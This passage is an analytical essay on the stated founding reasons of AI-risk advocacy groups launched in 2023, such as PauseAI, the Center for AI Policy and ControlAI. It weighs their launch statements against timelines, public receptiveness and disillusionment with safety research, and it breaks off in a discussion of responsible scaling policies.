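# Why the AI-risk advocacy groups of 2023 said they were founded

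## The groups founded in 2023 and the three reasons they might have had

In 2023 several new organisations began campaigning for governments to slow, pause or license the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They included the Campaign for AI Safety, PauseAI, the Center for AI Policy, the AI Policy Institute and ControlAI. Their founders feared that companies would build AI systems nobody could control, and that such systems might cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. The groups campaigned through protests, polls, advertisements, draft bills and meetings with legislators.

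The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the fear at book length in *Superintelligence* in 2014, nine years before these groups were founded. Many of the people who shared it worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Others worked on policy, though usually not directly with legislators. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, Larsen (2023) wrote that many existing groups were developing ideas and building influence to use later, while his own would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately.

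Public campaigning also made some people in the field nervous. Nik Samoylov, who ran a market research company, launched his group with a post, *Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), on LessWrong, a web forum where people had discussed AI risk for years. Several readers urged him to consult widely before acting. One warned him of the "unilateralist's curse": when many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will take it, even if most of the others think it harmful. So founders had to explain to allies as well as strangers why they were turning to politics, and why at that moment. The three possible reasons were that dangerous AI might be near, that the public and its politicians might have become willing to listen, and that technical safety research might be failing to deliver in time.

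### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early February 2023 the chatbot had more than 100 million users. On 14 March OpenAI introduced a more capable model, GPT-4. *Safety First* (Meaker, 2023), a magazine profile of PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, traced his alarm to the sudden growth that followed ChatGPT, although he had been interested in AI for a couple of years before.

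Later in March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Campaigners went on to use "pause" to mean a halt to training more powerful AI models until developers or governments meet stated safety conditions, which they also call a moratorium. Most of the groups that took up the word "pause" wanted one longer than six months.

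Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought six months was far too short. In a TIME article that same month, he argued for an indefinite, worldwide halt. A reporter then put his argument to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and people in the press room laughed. Samoylov took the laughter as a sign of how far public debate was from a position he considered sensible. His post was online by 1 April, when a comment on the forum linked to it.

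Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, whose signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its newsletter the following week, the Center reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". It also cited a new American research plan that called for work on the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and concluded that the White House's attitude had changed rapidly. The Center had organised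 the statement and had every reason to see it as a success, and a line in a research plan doesn't commit anyone to regulation, but officials who had laughed at the idea in March were including it in a planning document by May.

Meindertsma spent those weeks asking for an international meeting. In June he told Euronews (2023) that the most important thing was for one government to organise a summit and implement a moratorium. In November the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, while PauseAI protested outside the gates. The participating governments signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the United States and the United Kingdom each set up an AI safety institute around the same time. No government imposed a moratorium.

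### The groups and their dates

It is hard to say when some of these groups began. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma founded the movement in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold. It held its first public action on 23 May, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and in the press release for that protest PauseAI (2023) described itself as a new movement. By then it had a website, a chat server and a code of conduct for protesters, so somebody had been preparing for a while. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for funds, da Rui and Fournes recall only a handful of participants at the protest. For a volunteer movement of this size, "founded in May" may mean only that it first appeared in public in May.

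Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI took its name from the Future of Life Institute's letter and that the institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder. Goldman also describes PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. It grew out of her work in the United States in 2023 organising for a pause. Although the two organisations share a name and a cause, da Rui and Fournes stress that they differ in leadership and approach, so a statement from one is poor evidence of what the other believed.

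The Center for AI Policy poses a similar problem with dates. When Thomas Larsen announced it on 28 August 2023, it already had a team of three, outside advisers, initial funding from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and a legislative proposal. The reasons he gave in the announcement may therefore differ from those he had when he started. In a hiring notice that autumn, the Center for AI Policy (2023) described Larsen as a former technical AI safety researcher, so he would be a good person to ask whether disappointment with research drove people into politics.

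Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute in August with the results of a YouGov survey of American voters, conducted from 18 to 21 July. (The launch release, AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), lists Colson as founder in one paragraph and co-founder in another.) The institute's stated purpose was to measure public opinion on AI and present it to politicians.

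ControlAI, which names Andrea Miotti as its founder, was campaigning by November 2023, though its public work may have begun earlier. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, and some of those involved in the negotiations wanted to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* describes an effort in November and December to draw media and public attention to the proposed exemption.

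| Group | Founder or head | Country | First public date | Form | Main demand in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety | Nik Samoylov | Australia | By 1 April 2023 | Public awareness campaign | A stop to more capable AI, backed by laws and treaties |
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | Netherlands | May 2023 | Volunteer protest movement | An international summit and a pause imposed by governments |
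| AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | Daniel Colson | United States | August 2023 | Polling institute and think tank | Federal regulation and slower development |
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | Thomas Larsen | United States | 28 August 2023 | Lobby | A federal authority to license advanced AI, with emergency powers to shut development down |
| ControlAI | Andrea Miotti | United Kingdom, with a US nonprofit | By November 2023 | Campaigning and lobbying nonprofit | No exemption for foundation models in the EU's AI Act |
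| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore | United States | Organising in 2023, later a separate body | Protest movement | A pause |

The labels in the fifth column are rough. Samoylov's campaign, for instance, tested advertisements but also took part in formal politics. Samoylov's newsletter *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* reported two petitions under review at parliamentary offices and a response to the British competition regulator's request for information on foundation models.

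The groups used similar language, but their demands differed more. PauseAI wanted governments to halt AI development until they were sufficiently prepared. Larsen wanted Congress to create what he called a "stop button for AI". Under his proposal, a new authority would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and hold developers strictly liable for extreme harms. It could halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, only in a clear emergency. Someone could therefore support Larsen's bill and still think an immediate pause would be a mistake. Colson's institute asked for even less, at least in its launch release, which called for clear rules, a cautious approach and federal oversight.

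The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety do not belong in the table because they existed before 2023, though they had a large part in that year's events. Stop AI, whose members favour direct action against AI companies, is also excluded because it was founded in 2024. Goldman reports that its two founders had both been involved in PauseAI, and that Elmore says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law. The table may still be missing a few small groups. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI protesters could learn from the European campaigns against genetically modified crops, uses the Campaign for AI Safety and PauseAI as its examples when describing the first public protests over catastrophic AI risk.

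### Three reasons, three questions

Short timelines are the belief that AGI, or AI capable of doing great damage, is likely within years or about a decade. A founder who appeals to short timelines is explaining why the matter is urgent. Many people moved towards this belief in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's June newsletter quoted Hinton as saying he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away, and OpenAI as saying that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years.

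Public receptiveness is the claim that voters, the media or officials have become willing to hear about AI risk and to act on it. Founders use it to explain why politics could work now. Two terms from political science often accompany this claim. The Overton window is the range of ideas that people can put forward in public without others dismissing them. Extinction from AI was outside that range in the White House press room in March, but much closer to it after the heads of the leading companies put their names to the idea in May. A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of being adopted. Larsen used the term when he wrote that he wanted to pass meaningful legislation in "this policy window". An idea can stay inside the Overton window for decades without a policy window opening for it.

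Technical disillusionment means losing confidence that safety research will solve the problem in time. A founder who cites it is explaining why research is not enough. Saying that alignment is unsolved does not count on its own, because nearly everyone in the field would agree, including those who were content to keep working on it.

These views answer different questions, so a founder can hold all three, and it is difficult to justify founding a lobby with only one. Someone who expects AGI within five years but thinks alignment research is going well and politicians won't listen should probably join a research team. If she finds politicians attentive but expects nothing dangerous this century, she has an opportunity but no particular reason to use it on AI. If she despairs of current research but believes there are fifty years left, she might sensibly train better researchers. The case for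 political work in 2023 needed some support from each view, even where a founder mentioned only one. Founders can differ in how much weight they gave each view and in which one changed shortly before they decided to act.

The reasons also overlap, mainly because whether research will be ready "in time" depends on both when AGI arrives and how long the research takes. Suppose a founder expects AGI in ten years and a solution to alignment in eight. Then GPT-4 appears, and he revises the ten years to five. He now says that research will not be ready in time, though his opinion of the research has not changed. A second founder also expects AGI in ten years but decides, after working on alignment, that solving it will take thirty. She says the same thing as the first founder, but because she has become more pessimistic about the research.

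"Now" is ambiguous in much the same way. A policy window closes when attention moves elsewhere, however far away AGI is. Advocates who insist on acting this year may be responding to progress in the technology, the chance to pass legislation, or both.

Timing limited the reasons some founders could have given. When Samoylov wrote his post, the latest official response to the subject had been laughter, so he could hope for a receptive public but had little basis for saying there was one. By 23 May PauseAI could cite an American survey in which more than 60 per cent supported a pause. Colson and Larsen went public in August, after the Statement on AI Risk and Sunak's reply. A founder in August could have had all three reasons, and we cannot tell from the date alone which of them mattered most.

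## How to tell which reason a founding statement rests on

A group's launch date can rule out some reasons, but to choose among the rest, readers have to look at what the founder wrote and said. The motives stated there may differ from the ones that moved the founder, even if the founder is honest. Someone writing a launch post will pick reasons that make sense to the people she wants to reach, and may leave out others because they are too technical or too gloomy.

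In *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills went further and rejected the idea that motives are outward signs of something inside a person. He treated them as reasons that people claim as their own or attribute to others. The reasons people offer depend on the situation, and a "vocabulary of motive" is the stock of reasons that suits a given situation. Someone who resigns may tell her manager that she wants a new challenge and tell her friends that she could no longer stand the manager, and both reasons could be true.

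Readers can accept what Mills observed about situations without abandoning the idea of private motives. A launch text is weak evidence of why a founder acted, because she might have written much the same text if she had acted for another reason. For example, a founder who turned to politics after giving up on alignment research might still write a press release about the speed of AI progress, because journalists can follow that more easily. The same text is good evidence of what her group thought would persuade people, since the group chose the words for that purpose and published them under its name.

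Weak evidence of a founder's motive can add up, because a founder who invents a motive has to maintain the story for months in front of colleagues who know her, and some of them will ask about it.

### What campaigners are doing when they give reasons

Sociologists who study protest have a more detailed vocabulary for this. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) reviewed research on "framing", which is how activists interpret events to win support. Quoting their own 1988 paper, they wrote that activists simplify the world in ways meant to mobilise supporters, win over bystanders and demobilise opponents. They described three kinds of framing. Diagnostic framing means identifying a problem and deciding who or what to blame for it. Prognostic framing means proposing a solution and a plan for carrying it out. A forecast about AI is not prognostic framing, despite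 the name. Motivational framing means giving people a reason to join in.

A founder who says that safety research won't be ready in time is both offering a diagnosis and arguing against a rival solution, more research. Benford and Snow noted that campaigners typically explain what is wrong with other people's remedies as well as what is right with their own. They also cited some evidence that the diagnosis narrows the range of remedies a group will consider reasonable. A group that blames competition between AI companies will probably look for an outside authority to restrain them, while one that blames an immature science might ask for research money.

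Short timelines and public receptiveness belong mainly to motivational framing. Benford found that activists in the American nuclear disarmament movement used four vocabularies of motive: severity (how bad the threat is), urgency (how soon people must act), efficacy (whether action will work) and propriety (whether people have a duty to act). Short timelines concern urgency, and public receptiveness concerns efficacy.

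Benford also found that these vocabularies could work against each other. The more the activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less they felt able to do anything about it. They compensated by talking more about duty. AI campaigners faced a similar difficulty in 2023, since they were telling volunteers that a handful of rich companies might soon cause human extinction. Such a group has good reason to mention that most of the public agrees with it, even if no poll influenced the founder's decision. A founder who cites public support may therefore be explaining why she chose politics, or she may be trying to keep her volunteers from despairing.

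### What a policy window can explain

When founders say that the time is right for politics, they often borrow from the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams: the problems that get officials' attention, the proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together. Kingdon based this account on American health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

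Kingdon's "window" requires more than public attention, though campaigners often use the word to mean only that. The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarizes his book as saying that a window can open because of a new problem, a new definition of an old one, a change of government, or a change in the national mood. But somebody must also have a solution ready, and the obstacles must not be severe. A poll is evidence about the national mood, but it can't show that anyone has drafted a workable bill or that a legislator will sponsor it.

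According to the same summary, a window can close when the problem seems to have gone away, a crisis passes, a key official leaves, or advocates fail to settle on a single proposal. The groups of 2023 risked the last of these because their demands differed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also warns that a window can close before anyone has gathered enough evidence for a viable solution.

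Kingdon also gave a reason to separate the timing of a campaign from the beliefs behind it. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, that successful policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They have their proposal first, then look for a problem or a political change to attach it to. If a founder works this way, an open window explains why she launched in August and not in January, but not why she wanted the policy. When Larsen wrote of "this policy window", he was giving a reason to move quickly. He could have come to favour a licensing authority a month or several years earlier.

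Receptiveness is also partly a matter of interpretation. According to a summary in *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course reading list, the sociologists William Gamson and David Meyer argued in a 1996 chapter that activists frame political opportunities just as they frame problems. A campaigner who tells a minister that most voters want a pause is both reporting an opportunity and trying to create one.

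### Four tests for "mainly"

Most founding statements contain several reasons. Four tests help readers decide which one a group relied on most, though each test has a weakness.

The easiest test to apply is prominence, meaning where the reason appears and how much space the founder gives it. A reason in the headline probably mattered more to the group than one in the last paragraph. But writers arrange a text for its audience, and the best opening for a reporter may have little to do with why anyone founded the group. Prominence is therefore the test most open to the problem that Mills raised.

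A better clue is what changed before the founder started campaigning. If she had believed for ten years that AI could be dangerous, that belief alone can't explain why she started in 2023. Something else must have changed, and sometimes she says what it was, such as a new model, a poll, or a disappointing year of research. But many launch texts don't mention any such change, and founders can misremember what changed their minds, particularly after telling the story many times.

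A reader can test whether a plan depends on a reason by crossing out the reason and checking whether the plan still makes sense. A plan to lobby Congress this year makes no sense if no member will take a meeting, but it still makes sense if the founder is wrong about how many languages a chatbot speaks. This test is good at eliminating reasons the plan doesn't depend on, but less good at ranking the ones that remain, because a plan can depend on several at once.

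Comparing several documents shows whether a founder's reason recurs. If she gives the same reason to reporters, fellow researchers and legislators, she is less likely to have picked it to please any one of them. This evidence is strongest when the reason is awkward for the audience, as when someone tells a room of alignment researchers that alignment research is failing. It is weaker when members of a group are repeating its written talking points.

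Omissions need similarly careful interpretation. A press release that doesn't mention failed research is poor evidence that the founder had confidence in research, since few reporters would have known what she was talking about. The same omission in a long essay for other safety researchers would be much more informative.

### Reasons outside the three

Some of the most common reasons for campaigning on AI fall outside timelines, receptiveness and disillusionment. The most important example is experts' estimates of extinction risk. A researcher who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction is making a claim about severity, and might expect the catastrophe in five years or in eighty. Because campaigners so often mention extinction and short timelines together, a reader can easily count one as the other and overstate how much the founders relied on timelines.

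Another common reason is that companies cannot stop alone. If one company pauses, its rivals can overtake it, so each continues even if all would prefer to slow down. This explains why campaigners go to governments instead of asking companies to behave better. It doesn't explain why they went in 2023, because the same argument would apply in any year with several competing companies.

A founder may also feel a duty to warn people, which Benford and Snow called the vocabulary of propriety. This differs from receptiveness because someone can feel obliged to speak while expecting everyone to ignore her. Finally, founders point to a gap that no other group fills. Larsen did this when he contrasted his plan to lobby immediately with other organisations' decision to save their influence for later. A gap is a reason to start a new organisation instead of joining an existing one, but it only matters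 to someone who already thinks the work is worth doing.

### The Brussels press release, claim by claim

The English version of PauseAI's press release for its protest of 23 May 2023 contains nine main claims, which this table sorts by motive. PauseAI did not label the claims this way, so the sorting is an interpretation, and several rows are debatable.

| Claim by PauseAI | Reason it supports | Grounds for the sorting |
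|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that superhuman AI will end humanity | None of the three | Experts' estimate of severity, with no date |
| Hinton, Bengio and several technology leaders have warned of the danger | None of the three | Expert warning, again about severity |
| GPT-4 passed university entrance exams in March 2023, although a 2020 estimate had put this at 2050 | Short timelines | Progress 27 years ahead of a forecast |
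| Effective hacking and virus-writing may be only a few innovations away | Short timelines | Dangerous abilities may be near |
| The open letter for a pause has over 27,000 signatures | None of the three, though close to receptiveness | Signatories were mostly AI researchers and "tech luminaries", by PauseAI's description |
| A pause would allow work on legislation, on alignment and on adjusting society | None of the three, though close to disillusionment | Alignment is unsolved, but PauseAI did not call the research a failure |
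| More than 60% of the American public favours a pause | Public receptiveness | Voters are willing to support the demand |
| AI companies are in a race and will not stop voluntarily | None of the three | Companies cannot stop alone |
| Countries have reasons not to be the first to pause | None of the three | Governments have the same difficulty as companies |

That makes two claims for short timelines, one for public receptiveness, none for technical disillusionment and six for something else.

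The counts could change under another fair reading. A reader could fairly treat the exam and the hacking as a single claim about fast progress, and might also count the signatures as receptiveness because 27,000 people is a lot, whatever their occupations. Receptiveness would then lead short timelines by two to one. Only the zero for disillusionment is fairly safe. PauseAI wanted a pause partly so that researchers could work on alignment, which would be strange if it thought the work was hopeless. Someone could still argue that the group thought research would fail without a pause, but that is a claim about how much time researchers had, and the release contains no complaint about their progress.

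The claim about half of AI researchers needs caution for a different reason. No survey reaches every AI researcher, so "half" can mean at most half of the people who answered. People who answer a survey about AI risk may be more or less worried than those who don't, and their answers may depend on whether the question is about extinction or bad outcomes in general. To treat the claim as a fact about the field, a reader would need the survey's sample, response rate and exact question. Without them, the claim is evidence of what PauseAI told journalists in May 2023, not a measurement of what AI researchers believed. The exam forecast has the same weakness, because beating one person's guess by 27 years would be much less surprising than beating the median estimate of a large panel.

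### How the tests can disagree

Severity was the most prominent reason in the Brussels release. PauseAI opened its case with the researchers' estimate, and asked whether readers would board an aeroplane if half of the aircraft engineers gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Four alarming quotations followed, from Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The release discussed the speed of progress and public opinion only after these quotations. Of the three reasons that concern timing, receptiveness and research, short timelines were the most prominent, with a full paragraph compared with one sentence for the poll.

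The test of change favours short timelines more clearly. PauseAI wrote that "massive and unexpected leaps in capabilities" had prompted many experts to ask for a pause. This explains why other people signed a letter, so a reader has to infer that the same leaps moved PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma. The inference is reasonable, since Meaker's profile of him also traced his alarm to the growth that followed ChatGPT.

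Testing for dependence gives a different result again. PauseAI was demanding an international summit at which governments would agree to impose a pause. That demand didn't depend on the poll, because a government can attend a summit without the support of a majority of Americans. It did depend on the race, because governments wouldn't need to make the companies stop if the companies could simply agree to, and nobody would need the summit if each country were happy to pause first. It also depended on the danger being severe and, to some extent, on short timelines, since a pause would be much less pressing if dangerous AI were fifty years away. On the same web page, above the release, PauseAI explained its choice of Microsoft's building almost entirely by the race, citing the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

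Checking which reasons recur cannot settle which one this press release rests on. PauseAI also issued the release in Dutch, with all nine claims and only small differences. The English version has "the AI alignment problem" where the Dutch has AI safety research, and the Dutch sentence about the American poll is a little more tentative. But both versions were for the press, so the translation did not address a different kind of audience. Meindertsma's call for a summit on Euronews in June doesn't help much either, because he was repeating the demand, and people can repeat a demand for different reasons.

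When the tests give different answers, change and dependence should usually count for more than prominence, because building a plan around a reason one doesn't hold is harder than moving a paragraph to the top of a page. For the Brussels release, that makes short timelines the strongest of the three candidates, with receptiveness as a secondary reason. But PauseAI relied at least as much on the severity of the danger and the race between companies, so it would be wrong to call short timelines its main justification for the protest.

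### Web pages that change after publication

All of this assumes that the group published those words at the time. Groups edit their websites, often just to fix a broken link or update a number, but they may also rewrite their reasons as their strategy changes. An "about us" page is especially risky to quote as a statement from 2023, because it is meant to describe the group as it is now and may have been rewritten as late as 2025.

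Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save dated copies of pages, so a copy from May 2023 shows what visitors could read then. A reader who compares it with a copy from November can see which sentences changed in between, but not on which day. Some groups also keep the source files of their websites in a public repository, which records the date of each edit and usually the name of the person who made it. This history is more precise than occasional copies, but it may begin later than the website did, and its first entry may be a bulk import of older pages.

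Without either, the text may offer clues. On 30 April 2026, almost three years after the Brussels protest, PauseAI's page still described it in the future tense and listed the open letter at 27,000 signatures, although the letter eventually passed 30,000. Nobody seems to have updated the release, so most of the wording is probably original. An editor could still have changed one sentence without touching those details.

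## What the groups said when they launched

Nik Samoylov's launch post is about 300 words long, and he spent roughly half of it asking for help. He told LessWrong readers that the campaign was so far just him and his wife. He wanted people who knew about advertising, law, politics or accounting, or who could build a website. He admitted that he didn't know exactly how the campaign would run or which countries it should focus on.

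Samoylov began by agreeing with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Campaign for AI Safety* he wrote that the world must slow AI down radically and spend "unfathomable amounts" on alignment research. Laws and treaties would keep the situation under control for as long as possible, and he hoped someone would find a solution in time. Campaigners call this "buying time", which means delaying dangerous AI so that safety research has longer to succeed.

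Samoylov thought public understanding was missing. "Democracy does not work in darkness," he wrote, and people had to know about the dangers before they could do anything about them. He was starting a campaign because the public had not yet grasped the problem, rather than because it was already receptive. His plan did not need people to agree with him already, but it did need them to be open to persuasion. He hoped they would come round, and pointed out that few people laugh at nuclear weapons now.

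He explained his reasons more fully in his replies to comments than in the post. He had "lived happily believing AGI was just nonsense" after seeing one gimmick after another and little progress on anything general. Then, a couple of weeks earlier, he had a rude shock. The post was online by 1 April, so the shock probably came in mid-March, around the time OpenAI introduced GPT-4. He didn't name the model, so the link to GPT-4 is a guess based on the dates.

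Samoylov explained what had changed more plainly at launch than any other founder. The change he described is closest to adopting short timelines, though he gave no number of years. He used to think AGI was nonsense, so he had also changed his mind about whether it would arrive at all.

In the same reply he said he was "of the firm opinion" that nobody would solve alignment any time soon. He therefore thought the best course was to halt progress on new capabilities indefinitely. He couldn't see that happening without the force of law, so he thought politics would inevitably be involved. His argument depended on his pessimism about alignment research, because a solution due next year would make an indefinite halt unnecessary.

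This still isn't quite technical disillusionment, because a few weeks earlier Samoylov had thought there was no AGI to align, so he had no confidence in alignment research to lose. He may have become pessimistic about alignment at the same time as he became alarmed about AI, perhaps through Yudkowsky. He also wanted to spend far more on the research, which would be odd if he thought it was hopeless. And LessWrong was one of the easiest places to say that alignment was going badly, so we can't infer much from his post there about what he would have said elsewhere.

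### Why some readers wanted him to wait

The readers who urged caution had other concerns besides the unilateralist's curse. One recommended a course on AI governance and asked how Samoylov would keep government money for alignment from going to people who merely called their work alignment. The same reader preferred to leave decisions to researchers, because politicians would probably be clueless and too concerned with appearances. Another feared that ordinary campaign methods would bring out people's worst reasoning, but played down the warning as the view of "some rando in the field". Someone also found it odd that the campaign's website didn't name anyone.

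Samoylov thanked three of them and promised to consult others, but he kept his views on alignment and the need for law. One commenter replied that firm opinions were the problem and claimed that Elon Musk had created OpenAI without talking to anyone first. Another corrected this, saying that months before OpenAI existed, Musk had discussed the idea over dinner with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and several others.

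Some of these readers feared that politicians would listen and then do something foolish, not that the public would ignore Samoylov. Evidence that politicians had become more receptive would not have settled the argument for them, because receptive politicians could make matters worse. Events may have ended the argument instead. A supporter who later reposted one of the Campaign for AI Safety's newsletters declared the question of whether to do mass outreach "over", because several groups were already doing it or preparing to.

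### Slogans for a London pavement

PauseAI's volunteers planned to start a protest on Friday 19 May outside the London office of Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. They would then spend the weekend outside Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The protest was due to start four days before the Brussels protest that PauseAI counts as its first public action. The organisers hoped for up to 30 people.

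PauseAI published a list of 29 suggested slogans for the protest, not counting a line that links to quotations from experts. The organiser, Alistair Stewart, encouraged people to make their own placards. He didn't plan to print them in bulk because he was short of time and unsure which messages would work best.

| Theme | Slogans | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved alignment, understanding or control | 5 | "We haven't solved alignment"; "We don't know how AI works" |
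| Expert worry | 4 | "Experts are worried"; a 30% chance of bad outcomes, attributed to AI safety researchers |
| Other dangers and appeals | 8 | "What if AI goes rogue?"; "Pause the race to the bottom" |
| Remedies | 9 | "Don't build AGI"; "Global AI summit, now" |
| The hoped-for result | 3 | "Safe, secure, aligned AI" |
| When dangerous AI will arrive | 0 | |
| Public support for a pause | 0 | |

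The count of five could be as low as two, because only two of those slogans use the word "alignment", or as high as seven if a generous reader added the ones about AI going rogue and about being unable to pull the plug. The count of zero for dates is more certain. Four of the demands end in "now", but this refers to when governments should act, not when the danger will arrive.

At least one campaigner who planned to attend the protest thought AGI was almost here, so we shouldn't conclude that the protesters expected it to be far away. A forecast is hard to fit on a protest sign, and passers-by can't check it. In its Brussels press release a few days later, PauseAI included a whole paragraph on the speed of progress.

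"Solve alignment first" and "AI safety, then AI development" are both demands that safety work come first. Like the Brussels release, they assume that researchers could succeed with enough time. The list contains no claim that the public agreed, although it includes a suggestion for a global referendum on AI, which would appeal mainly to someone who expected to win it. The list's author marked that suggestion "more controversial".

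By the autumn PauseAI was also pointing to willing politicians, which the London list in May had not done. Announcing a protest at Bletchley Park for 1 November, PauseAI (2023) wrote that the UK was "on a roll", citing the £100 million the government was investing in AI safety and its plan for a safety institute. It called the summit a "golden opportunity". It also repeated a reason from the London list, that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI, and cited Hinton and Bengio for it.

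PauseAI's demand hardly changed in those months. The local newspaper report *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) described plans for the group's "biggest protest yet" in Parliament Square on 21 October, where campaigners would again ask for a global moratorium.

### Voters who agree but have other priorities

Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute relied on the public more openly than any of the other groups. In its launch release, AIPI said its core mission was to demonstrate that people have valid concerns about AI and want their representatives to regulate it. Politicians would then see that acting on AI was popular as well as right. If voters had disagreed, the institute would have had nothing to demonstrate, so its plan depended on a receptive public in a way that Samoylov's did not.

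But AIPI also conceded that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics", because the new technology had so far had only moderate effects. Salience is the weight voters give an issue compared with other issues. AIPI found that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development, but a politician can safely ignore that majority if hardly any of them would change their vote over it. The release therefore supports a modest version of receptiveness, in which voters agree with the campaigners when polled but care more about other issues.

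AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would use its polling to build relationships with lawmakers and put pressure on them. That is a sensible plan for a campaign group, but a pollster that wants to shape opinion has an interest in the results, so its questions deserve close scrutiny.

Colson also complained that not everyone knew governments could decide which AI experiments were worth the risk. This is a little like Samoylov's view that people didn't understand the danger, except that Colson thought they were already worried.

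The poll can't have been Colson's original motivation. AIPI commissioned it, so somebody must have decided to create the institute, or at least begun creating it, before seeing the results. Colson may have seen earlier polls. The release doesn't explain what changed his mind, so there is little evidence for applying the test of change.

Colson expected AI to become pervasive "in the coming years" and AIPI called for urgency, but neither gave a date for dangerous AI. They barely mentioned safety research. Colson wrote that nobody yet understood how the latest systems worked or what their risks were, and concluded that policymakers should be cautious. In the release, AIPI described his career as split between founding companies and research on sociology, history, military theory and catastrophic risk. It didn't present him as someone who had tried alignment research and given up, but the omission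 of alignment research from a press release is only weak evidence about why AIPI was founded.

### A short window and a long stop

Later that month, Thomas Larsen's group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), wrote about the politics of AI with more urgency. It said in its launch post that it wanted to "harness the current energy" and pass meaningful legislation while the policy window lasted. It didn't explain whose energy it meant, and voters, journalists, legislators and donors had all become more interested in AI that year.

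CAIP also said it believed governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years to avoid a catastrophe. To do that, they would have to secure computing resources, understand the risks and be prepared to shut projects down. CAIP had drafted its legislation to build that capacity.

The window of congressional interest explains only the timing. CAIP was lobbying for a licensing authority with emergency powers, rather than research grants or a voluntary code of conduct, because Larsen believed that governments might need to hold AI back for years. Without that belief, much of the bill would have lost its purpose. If Congress had lost interest in September, he could have kept the same bill and waited for another chance, and CAIP did say that it was also building a coalition for the future.

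It is less obvious which of the three reasons the multi-year stop supports, because CAIP didn't say what would happen during those years. Presumably researchers would use at least some of them to make AI safe. In that case, Larsen expected research to be years behind when dangerous systems became possible. That forecast is gloomy, but it is a fairly mild criticism of the research, since someone could believe it and still think alignment researchers were doing about as well as anyone could. The years might also go towards international negotiations or training competent regulators.

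CAIP gave no date for dangerous AI either. Its plan for a "stop button" suggests that the emergency might not be far off, since the government would need time to build the button beforehand. But a cautious government might want it ready even if it expected to wait twenty years.

The post was also a job advertisement and an appeal for money. CAIP wrote that it was short of funds and that donating to it would be "very impactful", so it had a financial reason to say that the window was closing. Still, the group had acted as if it believed this. It already had a legislative director and a proposal, which would be of little use if it expected Congress not to listen. It also said it was telling policymakers openly that the risk of extinction motivated its ideas, although a reason that sounded less strange might have been easier to lobby with.

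### Responsible scaling policies as a founding target

ControlAI was the only group that said it was founded to stop governments from endorsing a particular policy. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, a later account on its website, ControlAI says that it formed in October 2023, in the run-up to the Bletchley summit, and that the major AI companies had by then united behind "responsible scaling policies". The group therefore predates its campaign over the EU's AI Act by only a few weeks.

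A responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is a developer's own commitment to tie further scaling of its models to safety measures. Scaling here means making AI more capable, usually by training larger models with more computing power. Much of the idea came from Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has since renamed itself METR. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy covers:

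- the dangerous abilities that would make it unsafe to continue scaling,
- the protections the developer needs,
- the tests that would give early warning,
- what the developer will do if its protections fall behind, including whether it will pause, and
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

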